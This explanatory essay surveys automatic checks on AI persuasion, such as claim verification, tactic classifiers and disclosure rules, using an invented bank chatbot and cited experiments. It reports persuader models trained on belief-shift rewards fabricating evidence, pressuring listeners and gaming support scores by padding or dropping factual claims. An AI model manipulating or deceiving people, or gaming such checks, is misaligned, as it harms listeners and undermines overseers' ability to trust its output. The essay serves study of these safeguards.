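# Automatic checks on the means of AI persuasion

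## What cheap checks on persuasion are meant to do

Automatic checks on persuasion are software tests of the messages from a persuasive AI system, meant to limit the methods the system uses to change people's minds. They mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which companies and researchers already use to sell products, argue for political candidates and solicit donations. A check might verify the factual claims in a message, flag flattery or threats, or make sure the reader knows a machine is trying to persuade them. Checks are most needed when developers train a model to persuade, because training that rewards only changed minds rewards dishonest methods as much as honest ones.

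Suppose a bank's chatbot sends this to a customer who keeps £8,000 in a current account:

> You're clearly someone who plans ahead. Our Harbour Saver has paid an average of 5.1 per cent a year over the past three years, while inflation eats into whatever sits in a current account. The offer closes on Friday, and I'd hate for you to regret missing it.

Suppose too that the facts in the message are accurate. The account paid 7.2, 5.0 and 3.1 per cent in those three years, which does average 5.1. The message leaves out the yearly figures, the fee for withdrawals in the first year, and the fact that the bank reopens the offer every month.

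A program that verifies claims would pull out the three-year average rate, the remark about inflation and the Friday deadline, look them up, and pass them all. It would skip the compliment, which no database can confirm. A program that looks for pressure tactics would flag the compliment, the deadline and the talk of regret, and ignore the interest rate. A disclosure rule would make the bank add that the writer is software whose job is to move customers into this account, but change nothing else. None of these checks would examine the choice of a three-year average over the current rate, or whether the account suits a customer who needs the money in spring.

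The bank is invented, but researchers have built AI systems that sell. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a motor insurance sales agent trained on a reward with five parts: fit with a persuasion strategy, fit with the customer's intent, relevance, variety, and a judge's rating of qualities such as persuasiveness. None of the five is explicitly accuracy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose a free e-book with the help of a chatbot instructed to push certain titles. Of these people, 61.2 per cent picked a pushed title, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page with the same titles near the top. The researchers had chosen the pushed titles at random, so the merits of the books don't explain the difference.

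### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

The working definitions here come from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Persuasion is influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the listener could, at least in theory, resist. One form is rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Another is manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the listener's capacity to decide well.

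Others define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and says that manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. This is a useful rule of thumb but too narrow for the savings message, whose talk of regret works on the customer's feelings without telling her anything false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a definition common among experts, that manipulation is influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Philosophers dispute all of these definitions. In practice, an automatic check that reads only the message cannot observe the customer's awareness and has to estimate it from the wording.

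El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence that exercise improves health and, in the same session, shames a client about their body. The savings message also mixes the two.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's decision-making regardless of the result, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the new belief or action. Outcome harm depends heavily on the listener. The same advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. A false claim or a threat, however, is in the text, where software can find it. This is a good reason to start by checking the means rather than the results, but it doesn't establish that the means software can find cause most of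 the harm.

### Why a score for changed minds falls short

An outcome-only reward is a training signal that scores a persuader solely by how far the listener's belief or behaviour moved. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a clean example out of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model plays the prosecutor and argues for three rounds. Another plays a juror and reports, after each round, its probability that the defendant is guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is

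reward = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's probability before any argument and μ₃ is the probability after the third round.

The belief shift is the listener's stated belief after the exchange minus their stated belief before it. Studies with human listeners usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with chatbots moved political attitudes by about 10 points on average, compared with a control group. He likens this to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

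Suppose the bank's customer takes the juror's place and starts out 40 per cent convinced that she should move her savings. A plain comparison of rates and fees would take her to 65 per cent, and so would an invented consumer award. Each message scores 0.25. Nothing else about the messages enters the formula, so training strengthens both equally. If the invented award would instead take her to 70 per cent, training would favour it.

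Lies may sometimes persuade as well as the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards. For some participants the model argued against the theory, and belief fell by 12.1 points. For the others it argued in favour and was free to make things up, and belief rose by 13.6 points. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, although an automatic fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A reward based only on the change in belief would have been about the same in both cases.

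The averages hide the fact that large belief shifts were more often towards the truth. Arguments against the conspiracy theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 7 per cent that far. But a reward equal to the raw belief shift gives no extra credit for this pattern. Asking the listeners which arguments were better would not have helped either, because they gave the model that promoted conspiracies 4.11 out of 5 for argument quality and the one that debunked them 3.84.

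Wei and colleagues found that after training on this score, fabricated claims rose to more than four times their earlier number. An outcome-only reward can also be based on a purchase decision instead of a stated belief. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained a model on whichever of two sales pitches simulated customers chose.

### Cheap checks and three ways to apply them

A process constraint is a rule on how a persuader may reach its result. It is easily confused with a "process reward". *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses that term for credit for moving the listener's belief at each turn of the conversation, on top of credit for final agreement. This rewards success in more detail but doesn't restrict how the persuader achieves it. With both kinds of credit, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of conversations, against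 35.8 per cent for the best version with final credit alone.

A developer needs a test to enforce a process constraint. Claim-level verification splits a message into factual claims and checks each against evidence. A tactic classifier is a model that labels a message as using a named persuasion tactic, such as flattery or a threat. Disclosure is even simpler to test, since software only has to confirm that the required statement is there.

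These tests are cheap in the sense that software can run them on every output, without a person reading the message or following up on its effects. Costello and colleagues had a language model with web access rate 95,707 statements for accuracy, far more than human fact-checkers could be expected to check for a single paper. Measuring effects on people takes too much work to repeat for every message a chatbot sends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used nine studies with 10,101 participants to measure how one model affected people's beliefs and choices. In the finance task, participants split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed it with a chatbot that favoured one of the funds, and then split the sum again.

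Because these checks look only at tactics, they can miss influence that doesn't depend on them, as the same experiments show. In the conversations about public policy, one group talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics and another to a model told only to persuade. Tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first model's responses and 8.8 per cent of the second's, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or behaviour. This may be good news for the checks, since a persuader could perhaps give up the tactics without losing much influence. It also means that a fall in the number of flagged tactics is poor evidence that a persuader has become less influential.

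Given a test, a developer can act on it during training, before delivery, or in what the listener is told.

A penalty acts during training. Wei and colleagues drew up a list of 11 forbidden strategies, among them false information, threats and impersonating an authority, and took 0.3 off the reward for each one the prosecutor used:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of forbidden strategies used)

Each kind of forbidden strategy lowers the prosecutor's score by 0.3. A sceptical juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so using three kinds cancels out even a perfect result. Using one still raises the score if it moves the juror by more than 0.3. The penalty applies only once per kind, so a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty.

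A filter is software that tests each message after the model writes it, then blocks it, rewrites it or has the model write another. Filtering doesn't change the model, so the model has no chance to learn to evade the test unless the developer later trains it on the messages that passed.

A required statement gives the listener more information without changing the message. Identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure also tells them that the AI is trying to persuade them, of what, and by what method. Any protection depends on how the listener uses this information. Salvi and colleagues tried a rule of this sort in one version of their bookshop, where they warned people that the chatbot would promote some titles and labelled each of those titles "Sponsored".

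Telling a model to be honest may well help, but it is not one of these checks, because nothing happens to the model or the message when the model is dishonest anyway.

### How to read an auditor's score

An auditor model is a language model used as the tactic classifier, in training or in evaluation. Wei and colleagues gave theirs the prosecutor's arguments, the name and definition of one strategy, and an example from an unrelated topic. It had to answer 1 if the arguments used the strategy and 0 if they did not. The researchers checked for fabrication differently, because a language model was unreliable when asked directly whether evidence was invented. They gave the auditor a numbered list of the real evidence and had it extract every specific claim that matched no item on the list.

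Whether to trust such a model depends on how often it agrees with people, and raw agreement flatters it. Say that 5 messages in 100 contain a threat. A program that stamps "no threat" on everything will agree with a careful human 95 times out of 100 and be worthless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept to their usual rate of yes and no but gave their answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, which is what the lazy program scores. The auditor in the Old Bailey experiments agreed with human annotators on 95 per cent of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74 per cent, presumably because most strategies are absent from most transcripts. By the usual conventions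 0.81 is a good score. However, the check covered only 30 transcripts, and the annotators were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, which probably made them more likely to agree.

### Leftover manipulation and displacement

Even a perfectly accurate check covers only the forms of manipulation that someone thought to list. The check may remove those forms but leave others in place, which is called leftover manipulation. It may also cause the unlisted forms to increase, which is called displacement.

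The bank could train two versions of its chatbot, one with a penalty for false claims and one without, and have careful readers review 100 messages from each. The figures below are made up, and no message is counted in both columns.

| Version of the chatbot | Messages with false claims | Messages that mislead with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 40 | 30 |
| With the penalty, if manipulation falls across the board | 5 | 10 |
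| With the penalty, if there is only leftover manipulation | 5 | 30 |
| With the penalty, if there is displacement | 5 | 55 |

Finding some messages from the penalised chatbot that mislead with true claims is enough to establish leftover manipulation. Establishing displacement requires a comparison with a chatbot that had the same training without the penalty. The untrained model is the wrong baseline because training on an outcome-only reward can itself increase misleading tactics, and that increase would be wrongly attributed to the penalty. A tactic's share of manipulative messages can also rise without displacement. In the row with only leftover manipulation, misleading true claims go from 43 per cent of all manipulative messages to 86 per cent, though no more customers receive one.

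Manipulation that a check misses is easy to find, since every list leaves things out. The list behind the Old Bailey penalty classes 31 strategies as legitimate, including compliments, appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and framing that stresses what the listener stands to lose. Under that list, the savings message could probably avoid a deduction. Akbulut and colleagues used a different list of eight manipulative cues, which includes a false sense of urgency, so a deadline that the bank resets every month should count.

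## The case for verifying every factual claim

Lists of forbidden tactics disagree about whether to ban compliments and deadlines, but hardly anyone defends made-up facts, so false claims are an obvious first target for an automatic check. A more ambitious argument is that if chatbots change minds mainly by supplying facts and evidence, a rule that every factual claim must be true would cover most of what they do to persuade. A chatbot that followed the rule could then persuade people only as far as real evidence would.

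Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* gives the optimistic version of this argument. In his view, language models persuade as humans do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no secret words that unlock people's minds. People already cope with this kind of persuasion by talking to each other, following the news, consulting fact-checkers and running into the facts for themselves. As long as those methods keep working, he writes, persuasion "has to work with the grain of reality". Someone may win people over against the facts for a while, but the side whose case best fits the truth has the advantage.

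Stafford argues against panic and doesn't propose a verification rule. He expects that people will learn to distrust models that lie, and that those models will then lose influence. Someone who wants automatic verification can accept everything he says about evidence and still doubt that people will notice the lies.

### How much of the persuasion comes from facts

The main evidence comes from three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In all, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers measured how much more these people agreed with the position afterwards, in points out of 100, than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

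For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. In a basic prompt, they asked it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or imitate deep canvassing, in which a campaigner gets the listener to talk about their own experiences. In another, they asked it to concentrate on facts and evidence.

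The basic prompt moved people by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27 per cent more. The next-best prompt added only 1.37 points to the basic one, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across prompts, each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75 per cent among models that AI companies had trained for general use.

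These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts but not the number of claims, and a model told to use facts may also write longer or more confident messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing volume directly. They found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than humans, including champion debaters. They then made some models write at about the length and speed of a debater, which cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Under these limits, the models' 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

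The limit also cut the number of words, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of facts. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. Work on chatbots that debunk conspiracy theories also suggests that facts matter, because removing them was the only change that weakened the effect.

The evidence is weaker for behaviour than for opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own fundraising test, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and it increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. They didn't run a version without the facts, so we can't tell from the test how much the facts contributed. The evidence therefore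 supports a verification rule more strongly for a chatbot that argues about immigration than for the bank's savings chatbot, whose job is to get customers to move money.

### More claims, more errors

The models in the 2025 experiments made 466,769 checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. This threshold is generous, since a claim that scores 55 is hardly reliable. On a sample of the claims, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

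The models were less accurate where they were more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell in two separate experiments, from 70 to 56 per cent and from 82 to 72 per cent.

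Further training often had the same effect. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict belief change, then picked the one to send. In another method, the researchers trained models to copy the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
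| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |

The researchers estimated that a persuader combining every effective method would have an effect of 15.9 points. They also estimated that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, even without any instruction to lie, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the conditions they tested.

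It is less clear that the false claims contributed to the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. The errors look like a by-product of trying to supply more facts. Stafford compares this to bullshit in the philosophers' sense, talk produced without regard to whether it is true.

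If that is right, a persuader under a verification rule should be able to replace its false claims with true ones and persuade about as well as before. A company with a decent product might welcome such a rule, but it will do little for someone who worries about how much influence chatbots have. However, the fabrication test was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so we can infer little from the test about a model that lies freely. The rule also seems to matter more when the conclusion itself is false, as Costello and colleagues found when they restricted a model that promoted conspiracy theories to true claims.

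Listeners are poor at spotting inaccurate claims themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These findings cast some doubt on Stafford's expectation that liars will lose trust. He means in the long run, and these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, but trust won't fall unless someone finds the lies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

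### How software checks a message

Most systems follow the routine set by FActScore (2023), which splits a text into small "atomic" facts and reports the fraction that a reliable source supports. SAFE (2024) uses a language model to search the web for evidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the main later systems as variations on this approach. The routine has five steps, illustrated here with the bank's savings message.

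To extract the claims, a language model reads the message and lists what can be checked. VeriScore, another system from 2024, accepts a claim only if it describes a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. This definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025, *VeriFastScore*). The claims extracted from the savings message are those about the interest rate, inflation and the deadline.

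Each claim has to make sense on its own before the program can check it. "The offer closes on Friday" is useless as a search query, so the program has to add the name of the bank, the account and the date. If it attaches the deadline to the wrong account, every later step will check a claim the bank never made.

To retrieve evidence, the program searches the web or a fixed collection of documents. For the Friday deadline, the most relevant page is probably the bank's own, which may just repeat the claim. A careful developer would have the checker look for past versions of the offer, or at least give less weight to pages the persuader wrote.

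**Judge.** A model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the search found nothing. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a competition in checking real-world claims that uses four verdicts instead: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last might apply to the bank's choice of a three-year average.

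**Aggregate.** The program combines the separate verdicts into a score for the whole message, or passes on a list of the claims that failed.

### Accuracy and cost

The early systems were slow. SAFE can need up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim: two to rewrite it and decide whether it is relevant, five to write search queries, five for the searches, and one for the verdict. VeriScore makes about 60 calls and takes about 100 seconds to check a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which made the process 6.6 times faster, or about 15 seconds per response. The faster method lost some fidelity, as its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80.

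Other designs save money by searching less. *FIRE* (2024) lets the model rely on its own knowledge and search only when necessary, and reports model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower than earlier methods, at similar accuracy. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence to settle some claims without searching. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group related claims and reuse the evidence from one search for several of them.

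Zheng and colleagues compared their system with its predecessors on responses that human annotators had labelled. The last column of the table gives the error that matters most for persuasion, the share of unsupported claims that the system marked as supported.

| System | Year | Searches per response | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 2023 | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 2024 | 106.9 | 65.6% |
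| VeriScore | 2024 | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 2024 | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 2025 | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 2026 | 3.1 | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over this set and a second one. Checking now takes far fewer searches, but the best system still lets through more than a third of the claims it should stop. Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, let through 42.1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues built EAVer and ran the comparison themselves, which is a reason to wait for independent results. However, they ran EAVer on a fairly small model, so a larger one might do better.

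An error rate like this matters less when the persuader lies a lot. If each false claim had an independent 36 per cent chance of passing, five false claims would all pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The errors won't be independent, though, because the checker will tend to miss false claims about the same obscure product for the same reason.

Real-world claims are harder still to check. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested one small open model on three sets of claims. On real-world claims, it gave the right verdict 65.0 per cent of the time, even with a small store of evidence gathered by human annotators. When it had to search the full collections of sources, accuracy on the three sets fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

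More searching didn't fix this. With the small stores, more elaborate search strategies used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain, because the system usually had the right evidence already. In one case, the system checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. It found a sentence that contradicted the claim, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard detected that no passage backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Such safeguards lowered accuracy on the real-world claims by six points. Developers may do better to improve the model's judgement of evidence than to pay for more searches.

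Time also matters if the check has to run before the listener sees the message. The 2025 competition in checking real-world claims required open models and allowed at most a minute per claim. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that systems took between 7 and 54 seconds per claim. The winner, which was also the slowest, scored 0.33 on a strict measure that counts a correct verdict only when the evidence behind it is good enough. At those speeds, checking the 37 claims in a typical conversation with one of the newer models one after another would take between 4 and 33 minutes. Software can check them in parallel, but even 7 seconds is a long delay for a chatbot that normally replies in under a second. During training nobody is waiting for the reply, so a slow check is less of a problem.

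Long messages also make false alarms more likely. If a checker wrongly fails 5 per cent of true claims, a conversation with 37 claims, all of them true, has only about a 15 per cent chance of passing without a false alarm. A filter that blocked any message with a failed claim would therefore penalise the persuaders that offer the most evidence, which is one reason to use a score instead.

### The support score

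The usual score divides the supported claims by the checkable ones:

support score = supported claims / checkable claims

Rajendhran and colleagues define factual precision as the share of a message's checkable claims that are supported. A message with ten checkable claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.8. *DailyReport* (2026) scores the reports of AI search systems in the same way.

| Version of the message | Supported | Checkable | Score |
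|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Without the two false claims | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| With the two false claims and ten extra true ones | 18 | 20 | 0.9 |
| With opinions in place of every claim | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The check is meant to get false claims deleted, and the score fully rewards deleting them. The third version is a worry because the ten extra claims could be trivial, such as the year the bank opened, and the listener would still hear both falsehoods. The fourth version leaves nothing to score, so the developer has to decide how to score a message with no factual claims. If it gets full marks, a persuader can escape the check by making no such claims.

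Rajendhran and colleagues close this gap by giving zero to any response without a supported claim. To stop models from gaming the score with very short answers, they also add a term for the number of claims:

R = min(1, checkable claims / K)

where K is the median number of checkable claims in the responses under comparison. The final score combines the support score P with R:

final score = 2PR / (P + R)

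If K is ten, the original message has P = 0.8 and R = 1, which gives a score of 0.89. Without the two false claims, it has P = 1 and R = 0.8, which also gives 0.89. So the persuader gains nothing by deleting its false claims, and has to replace them with two true ones to reach 1.0. This scoring suits a model that answers questions, since a short answer may be a poor one. It suits a persuader less well because it rewards adding claims up to the median, and the number of claims seems to drive persuasion.

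A developer who wants to discourage lies could instead subtract a fixed amount for each unsupported claim. The original message would lose two units, deleting its unsupported claims would bring the loss to zero, and padding it with supported ones would make no difference. A message of pure opinion would also lose nothing. How much that matters depends on how well opinion persuades, and the experiments with the eight prompts suggest that a persuader is much less persuasive without facts. Only experiments can show how models respond when developers train them on factuality scores.

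### What the check leaves out

Opinions and advice aren't checkable claims, so "you should move your savings" goes unchecked, although it is the whole point of the bank's message. A prediction such as "rates will fall next year" can't be verified yet. A program that checks claims one at a time also misses framing, since it will approve both "nine in ten customers are satisfied" and "one in ten customers is dissatisfied".

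Omission is harder to detect because the checker needs to know what should have been included. Liu (2025) tested models against reference sets of facts that a good answer should contain, and found that a high share of supported claims doesn't always come with good coverage of those facts. Someone could write a reference set for a savings account, listing the current rate, the yearly rates and the withdrawal fee, but the two sides of an argument about immigration would disagree about which facts to include.

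The verdict for cherry-picking could in theory catch some selective use of evidence, but it is among the verdicts that software handles worst. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that most top systems in that year's competition did much better on supported and refuted claims than on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that a year later no system scored above 0.1 on either of the latter two categories.

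Defenders of verification can accept all this and reply that the check only needs to remove the most harmful means. A customer can discount an opinion or ask for the yearly figures behind a flattering average. But if she hears about an award that doesn't exist, careful reasoning won't help her, because it starts from a false premise. When a claim fails the check, the bank also gets evidence it can inspect and dispute, which a complaint about tone doesn't provide.

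Verifying every factual claim would also favour the side with the better case, even if every omission and slanted phrase were left in place. A persuader allowed to invent facts has unlimited evidence for any conclusion, but one that isn't has to use the evidence that exists, and there should be less of it for a false conclusion.

How much a rule against false claims constrains a persuader must depend on the topic. Someone who claims that a government staged a moon landing will quickly run short of true evidence. But most political questions have plenty of facts on both sides, easily enough for a nine-minute conversation, the average length in the 2025 experiments. On those questions, a persuader could follow the rule perfectly and still mislead by paltering, which means choosing true statements that leave a false impression.

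## The case for screening out flattery, pressure and emotional exploitation

Paltering involves factual claims, so a better fact-checker might one day catch it, but other manipulation involves hardly any claims. The savings chatbot's talk of regret, for example, plays on the customer's feelings without telling her anything false.

Even a perfect fact-checker would therefore pass a message that relied on fear, guilt, urgency, flattery or dependence. But the persuader has to put these into words, and the words are often easy to recognise. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. If the company behind the chatbot wants people to depend on it, the chatbot might mention how introverted the user is and say "I can be the one place you come to". A fact-checker would have nothing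 to look up, but most readers would notice that the reply encourages the user to depend on the chatbot.

The same training that teaches AI persuaders to lie also teaches them to apply pressure. In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues found that an outcome-only reward increased the use of fabrication and other forbidden strategies. Belief coercion, which means telling the juror outright what to conclude, was among those that grew most. The prosecutor began to write sentences such as "I urge you to update your belief".

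Telling a model to be truthful doesn't remove the pressure either. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, the model with no instruction to manipulate still used manipulative tactics in 8.8 per cent of its replies, even though it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

It is harder to show that such tactics add influence. They made no measurable difference in the policy conversations. In the finance conversations, however, people who were neutral or already leaned towards the fund the chatbot was promoting were more likely to become more convinced if they talked to a model told to manipulate than if they talked to the truthful version. In the health task, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the manipulative model was also better at getting them to switch. These results favour screening, though not decisively. Only the truthful version was told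 not to deceive, so the manipulative model's advantage may have come from falsehoods rather than pressure.

Shen and colleagues' own experiment is less encouraging. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and gave the model a hidden goal in some conversations. They then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects over the transcripts. The manipulation these prompts detected was unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. Two of the projects dealt with film dialogue and courtroom transcripts, so their prompts may not have suited advice. But Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden goal alone steered people nearly as well as explicit psychological tactics.

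El-Sayed and colleagues would have a reason to screen for manipulative tactics even when the tactics change nobody's mind, because manipulating someone is a harm in itself, a process harm. On this view, a bank's chatbot shouldn't threaten customers even if the threats don't persuade anyone to open an account. El-Sayed and colleagues add that people agree more widely about process harm than about which outcomes are harmful. Someone who only wants to limit how much influence chatbots have may still conclude that screening for tactics isn't worth much.

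### How a tactic classifier is built

The developer starts by listing tactics and defining each one. The definitions matter more than the names. If "time pressure" means giving someone limited time to decide, it covers every real deadline, including the last day for filing a tax return. Narrowing it to creating a false sense of urgency leaves out some deadlines, but the classifier then needs information about which deadlines are real.

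People then label examples, either to train the classifier or to test it. Akbulut and colleagues used 499 replies from 271 conversations, some between real people and chatbots and some synthetic. They collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, plus more from experts and their own team. Because these examples were about public policy, the researchers didn't use the classifier on the finance and health conversations.

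The developer also has to choose a model. The quickest option is to prompt an auditor model with the definition and perhaps a few examples. To add a tactic, the developer only has to write another definition. The developer can instead train a model on labelled examples, which El-Sayed and colleagues say tends to work better. The usual methods need between 100 and 10,000 examples, although one team got strong results on other safety tasks with as few as 80. Jigsaw, which developed a widely used tool for spotting toxic comments, has trained classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation (setting "us" against "them").

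Checks also differ in how much text they read at once. Akbulut and colleagues had their auditor judge each reply and reported the share of replies with at least one cue. Wei and colleagues gave their auditor everything the prosecutor had argued over three rounds. Reading more of the conversation at once matters for dependence, which can build up over weeks of friendly, unremarkable messages. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small for the user to notice.

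Some auditors answer only yes or no. Wei and colleagues also let theirs quote the passage that best supports its answer, which makes a mistaken verdict easier for a person to spot. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, used a scale of 0 for no sign of a tactic, 1 for an ambiguous case and 2 for clear evidence. Other classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the tactic counts as present. With made-up scores, the savings message might come out like this:

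| Passage | Tactic | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're clearly someone who plans ahead" | Compliment | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| "The offer closes on Friday" | Time pressure | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| "I'd hate for you to regret missing it" | Appeal to regret | 0.60 | Yes | No |

A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would remove the compliment, which is probably the least harmful of the three, but leave the pressure. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a tactic is present, not how harmful the tactic is. So the developer needs a separate threshold for each tactic, low for threats and higher for compliments.

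If the developer uses the scores as a penalty in training, each tactic can have its own weight instead:

penalty = sum over tactics of (weight × score)

With weights of 0.1 for the compliment, 0.3 for the deadline and 0.2 for the regret, the savings message loses 0.095 + 0.255 + 0.12 = 0.47. If the message moved the customer from 40 to 65 per cent convinced, it would gain 0.25, so training would discourage it. A developer who wanted weights that vary by tactic, instead of Wei and colleagues' flat 0.3, could start with El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of persuasive mechanisms by risk, which puts deception and tactics such as threats at the top, flattery in the middle and personalisation at the bottom. They call the ranking inexact and designed it to decide which safeguards to build first.

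### Where the lists disagree

Researchers have drawn up very different lists of tactics for a classifier to look for. El-Sayed and colleagues cover six broad mechanisms, from building trust to altering how choices appear. Akbulut and colleagues took eight cues from that work after asking outside experts which ones most threatened people's ability to deliberate. Liu and colleagues list 15 unethical tactics. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew on decades of social science to list 40 techniques. They used the list to study how people talk language models into breaking their safety rules. Wei and colleagues adapted it into a list of 42 for the Old Bailey penalty.

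In the table, "no entry" means that a list has no item for the tactic, though a broader item may catch some cases.

| Tactic | El-Sayed and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to fear | Listed | Listed | Listed, mainly if exaggerated | Allowed |
| Appeals to guilt | Listed | Listed | Listed | Allowed |
| Deadlines and shortages | No entry | Listed if false | Listed if false | Allowed |
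| Compliments | Listed | No entry | Only as "love-bombing" | Allowed |
| Threats | Listed | No entry | Listed | Forbidden |
| Framing | Listed | No entry | No entry | Allowed |
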